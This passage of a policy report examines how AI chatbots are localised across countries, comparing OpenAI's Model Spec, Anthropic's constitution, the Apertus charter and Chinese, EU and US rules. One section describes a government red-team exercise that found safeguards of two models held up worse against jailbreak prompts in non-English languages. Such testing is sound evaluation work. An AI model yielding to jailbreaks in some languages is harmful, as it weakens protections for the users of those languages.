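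OpenAI makes further promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify in each answer anything it has added.

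OpenAI's rule about facts is easy to apply to some questions. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government says Estonia joined voluntarily. Many Estonian pupils speak Russian at home. Under the rule, a pupil who asks in Russian what happened in 1940 should get the same account as a classmate who asks in Estonian.

"Balance" is harder to apply, because every curriculum has to choose what to cover. A course for Estonian pupils will spend weeks on the Soviet occupation of 1940, while one for Brazilian pupils may not mention it. The rule can work only if it covers how a given question is answered and leaves schools free to decide which questions to teach.

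The promise to mark each omission is the most valuable one in the policy, because users usually see only their own answer and can't tell what is missing. But OpenAI can mark only the omissions it knows about. If a model's answers reflect a government's outlook because of its training text, nobody has ordered a change that OpenAI could mark.

### Which products the promises cover

The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities. The 2025 Model Spec encourages administrators of these subscriptions to follow the additional promises but does not require them to. OpenAI may well keep these promises in Estonia, but its main example of localisation seems to fall outside the rule that localisation cannot change the facts.

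A second local version raises the same problem more sharply. On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working with the technology firm G42 on a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the project said it would accommodate the country's political outlook and restrictions on speech. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, one source said the UAE wanted it to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, adapted to local law and with notices to users.

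If these reports are accurate, people in the UAE will have two versions of the chatbot, each with its own rules. An official can reasonably use a version that reflects the government's outlook to draft a press release. The greater worry is if officials also use it to find out what is happening in the country, because the policy does not promise to notify them when the chatbot leaves something out.

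Companies that build products on OpenAI's models also have considerable freedom. The 2025 Model Spec gives each rule one of five levels of authority. *Root* rules bind everyone. *System* rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by *developer* rules, *user* rules, and finally *guidelines*, which a model may set aside because of context alone. The rule on objectivity is at the user level, so a developer can switch it off with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

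These levels also determine what localisation can change. In consumer products, localisation must not override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. But the rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so localisation can override it. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about Tiananmen Square, which the assistant should answer by describing the 1989 massacre and its censorship in China, rather than refusing or discussing the square's cultural heritage. A local version that refused would still probably violate a user-level rule against withholding information that would change someone's understanding. An auditor therefore has to read several sections together to find out whether OpenAI has promised an answer.

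### Judgements that are neither tone nor fact

OpenAI's policy refers to "reflecting cultural norms and values", but its rule mentions only language, tone and facts. The fairness of the parents in the paternity case is not a matter of language, tone or fact, so the policy does not make clear whether a Chinese version of ChatGPT may side with the parents while an English one sides with the girlfriend.

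The 2025 Model Spec gives a partial answer. On moral questions, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exceptions are fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which it should clearly call wrong. ChatGPT should therefore explain in both languages why people might side with the parents or the girlfriend. Giving opposite verdicts in the two languages would be a defect, regardless of which verdict local people prefer.

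OpenAI's example of a moral question, whether euthanasia should be legal, concerns public policy, but people more often want advice about their own lives. A chatbot can take sides in such advice without announcing a verdict, for instance by suggesting what to say to the parents. Under the Model Spec, the model should also answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity", but cultures differ about where that is. If a chatbot were asked whether it is acceptable for two men to live together as a couple, many people in Amsterdam would find a survey of perspectives insulting, while many people in Kampala would find a plain yes outrageous. A provider has to decide whether such a question is open before it can apply a rule about open questions.

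According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 update adds that the model should by default follow relevant social norms, and should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear.

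A model that favoured family loyalty because it expected a Chinese reader to like the answer would break that last restriction. The default on social norms could conflict with this restriction, since the relevant norms in the paternity case might be those of the person asking, the parents or the town where they all live. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Worked examples in which the people involved have conflicting norms would help both the model and its auditors.

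### Three published standards

Anthropic and the Swiss developers of Apertus have also published the values they want their models to follow, but made quite different choices about who can change those values.

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, and otherwise relies mostly on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its opinions to itself, as a civil servant might. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and prefer to act in ways that people with very different values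 could reasonably accept.

Businesses that deploy Claude can change many of these defaults, but they cannot make it work against its users. For example, Claude must always tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, though it need not say why. This protection is weaker than OpenAI's promise to state the reason when something is left out for legal reasons, but it applies in other companies' products as well as Anthropic's own.

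Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its developers wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" based on values they associate with the Swiss constitution and political tradition, such as neutrality and consensus-building, and asked a small sample of Swiss residents whether they agreed with it. During training, another language model graded possible answers to controversial questions against the charter. Anyone may download and retrain Apertus, so the charter cannot bind versions that other people make.

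| | What is fixed | What may vary | Who may vary it | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Red lines and other root rules; in consumer products, also the substance and balance of facts | Language and tone; viewpoint, if someone explicitly asks | OpenAI, then developers, then users | Compare answers with detailed public rules and examples |
| Anthropic's constitution | Hard constraints and some protections for users | Most defaults, including balance on political questions | Anthropic, then businesses that deploy Claude, then users | Compare answers with a public text that leaves much to judgement |
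| Apertus's charter | Nothing, once someone has downloaded the model | Everything, including the charter's values | Anyone | Inspect the training data and code, and run tests on a private copy |

Apertus is thus the easiest model to inspect, but its values are also the easiest to remove. Its Swiss developers' openness let researchers test it on their own computers and find a gap between its refusals in French and German that nothing in the charter would justify.

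Detailed rules make a closed model easier to check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". OpenAI does not claim that its models already meet the target, and says that it usually writes the Model Spec for up to three months ahead. It also says that the Model Spec covers only the model, so an auditor who finds that a local version leaves something out may have to look for the cause elsewhere in the product.

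*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Outsiders could translate these scenarios and see whether compliance falls in Estonian or Swahili. That would show whether a model follows the same standard across languages, which is more useful than knowing whether it gives the same answers. Anthropic has also published a test of political even-handedness, but it focuses mainly on American politics.

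### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. It uses these terms much as this report does, except that a company that builds a system on someone else's model and sells it under its own name also counts as the provider of that system. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers that fail to do so.

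The Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* uses, which include marking pupils' work and deciding who gets a job. The provider of a high-risk system must test and document it, and must use data suited to the place where people will use it, so the Act requires some local adaptation. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of these duties until December 2027.

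A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, if an Estonian school authority takes a general chatbot that explains algebra and uses it to mark exams, the authority takes on the provider's duties because the new use made the chatbot high-risk.

For the underlying model, the test is different. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that retrains a model as the provider of a new one only if

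*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original)

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the retraining would have to take more than 10²⁵. Adapting a model to a country normally takes a tiny fraction of that.

This threshold makes sense for dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with computation, but it is a poor measure of changes in values. Waight and colleagues showed that a few thousand state-scripted articles can be enough to shift a model's answers. A company that trained a European model on such articles would not become the model's provider under the guidelines. If it sold the result as a chatbot under its own name, it would be the provider of that system, but its main duty outside high-risk uses would be to tell people they are talking to a machine.

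In 2023, **China** required AI providers to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for this requirement, and a 2025 national standard builds on it. A provider must write at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The provider must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and customs, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those.

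This rule is very clear by the standards of accountability, because it states what the model must do and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. Its faults lie in what it requires and who may question it. The rules also do not apply to services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so they do not oblige a Chinese company to restrict what its model tells someone in Brazil. If the model restricts its answers there anyway, the company cannot simply say that the law required it.

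**The United States** has no general federal law on the political content of AI models, but an executive order of July 2025 sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and must show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the government's budget office gave agencies guidance on which documents to demand from sellers.

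The order's exception for judgements that users can find out about is sensible and close to the test of disclosure. Its examples are less neutral, since it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology and names no counterpart on the right. A seller working out what counts as partisan has to consider who wrote the order as well as its general terms.

### When one behaviour cannot satisfy every law

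Suppose a provider wants to sell one chatbot to a federal agency in Washington and offer it to the public in Shanghai, and a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The answer that OpenAI's Model Spec recommends would almost certainly break the Chinese rules. An answer that omitted the massacre would satisfy the Chinese regulator but fail the American requirement of historical accuracy. Refusing to answer would hardly count as truth-seeking either, so the provider must make the chatbot behave differently in each country or give up one of the markets.

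The provider could still follow one rule in both places, such as answering fully unless local law forbids it and telling users about any omission. But a government that wants people to forget an event also has reason to forbid the notice, and the provider would then have to hide the omission or leave the market. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it does not face this choice there.

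Other conflicts are less serious than they look. Once the high-risk duties apply, a company that sells a recruitment tool in France will have to check its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The American order includes "unconscious bias" in its list of objectionable concepts. Yet correcting unrepresentative data does not require a model to promote any doctrine, so one tool could probably satisfy both governments, even if the company described it differently to each.

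These laws also mean that complying with local law does not reliably show respect for local culture. OpenAI's root rules include a ban on violating applicable laws, and Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version gives this more emphasis. Part of the highest level of the Model Spec therefore depends on laws that governments set. The red lines against persecution and mass surveillance limit how governments can use this influence, provided that OpenAI enforces them against a paying customer.

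### Whether safeguards hold in every language

Limits shared across local versions of a model must work as reliably in Telugu as in English. Government institutes that test AI have checked this together through an international network. Singapore's institute led an exercise, published in 2025, with partners from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

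The partners tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who spoke the language checked its judgements.

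The safeguards generally held up slightly worse in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. The gaps varied with the type of harm, so a Kenyan regulator could not judge a model's safety in Kiswahili from a single figure. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But even a modest gap is a clear failure of consistency, because no community's customs call for more help with fraud.

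The exercise also exposed problems with the measurements. The model that acted as judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers, and its reliability differed between languages. An institute that relied on it alone could mistake the judge's errors for failures of the safeguard. Literal translation was also a problem, since a prompt may need different local details to describe the same crime. The partners recommended adapting the prompts to each culture and giving the human reviewers clearer instructions.

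This method suits shared limits because the right answer is the same everywhere. To test whether a local version has adapted well, the institutes would need different cases, where the right answer varies from place to place. The method would still be an easy way to check localisation for side effects. Estonia's institute, for example, could run the same prompts on the ordinary ChatGPT and on the version for students to find out whether adding the curriculum had weakened anything else.

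### Attempts at a common minimum

Governments have tried to agree on minimum rules for AI in every country, like those philosophers and lawyers have proposed. The broadest attempt is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 UNESCO member states adopted in November 2021. It calls for fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for both human rights and cultural diversity. Much of this is too general to decide a case, but one provision says definitely that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

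China, which runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, was among the states that adopted this provision. The recommendation is not binding, and UNESCO cannot punish a state that ignores it, but critics inside and outside a country can quote it back to a government that accepted it. They cannot use it that way against the United States, which was not a UNESCO member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

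Britain proposed a narrower agreement on 30 November 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham's government says it will use its presidency of the G20 next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
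3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British government under Burnham worries most that AI systems could soon improve themselves without human control. This threatens all cultures alike, so countries are more likely to agree on it than on family life or free speech. The government intends to seek such an agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament want stronger domestic oversight sooner.

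In the British text, the first guardrail is that AI "does what we want". It leaves open whose wishes count, the hardest question for local versions, so a ruler who wants a chatbot to praise him could sign it. The third guardrail would help more. If independent experts could inspect a model in every country that joined, they could compare its local versions, which no national regulator can easily do alone. The compact is still only a proposal, and the British AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards that would define what the experts may see.

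### A record for each local version

An outside expert who gains access to a local version needs to know what changed and why. OpenAI already publishes a dated list of product changes, *Model Release Notes*, where it reports updates to the Model Spec, new and retired models, and some of its own mistakes. For example, the company accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in one setting on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February.

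The dates matter because a conversation can switch models. According to the same notes, GPT-5.1 disappeared from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, and conversations that had used it continued automatically on a newer model. A student who then reopened a February conversation to show her school a bad answer would have been talking to a different model, perhaps without realising it.

A record for a local version would also need to include the change, the reason for it, its author, the date and the test results. An entry for an invented Belgian counselling service might look like this.

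| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | When the family lives in Belgium, the chatbot explains when a Belgian court can order a paternity test. |
| Reason | Courts' powers to order tests differ between countries and affect what the family can do next. |
| Author | The service's legal adviser wrote the instruction, and the service's director approved it. |
| Date | In force since 1 October 2026, with the model version and full instructions on file. |
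| Test results | On 400 matched questions in Dutch, French and English, correct statements of the law rose from 71 to 97 per cent. The flip rate between languages for verdicts on the parents stayed at 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for rewording in one language. The chatbot refused every request to forge a test. |

The reason given for a local change should describe a condition that could also hold elsewhere, which "Suits Belgian users" does not. If a government demanded the change, the entry should say which government did so rather than describe the demand as a local custom.

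The tests have to include cases that the change should not affect. In the Belgian example, the new instruction concerns only the law, so a jump in the flip rate for verdicts would have revealed a side effect. The service should rerun the tests whenever the provider replaces the model, even if its own instructions have not changed.

Not all of this needs to be public. For example, a list of the exact prompts a chatbot refuses could help people get around the refusals. The service could publish the change, the reason for it and a summary of the results, and give the rest to a regulator on request.

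Most of the differences that researchers have found between languages would have no entry in the record, because nobody decided on them. A provider that discovers such a difference should record it and leave the author blank until it either corrects the difference or adopts it and gives a reason.
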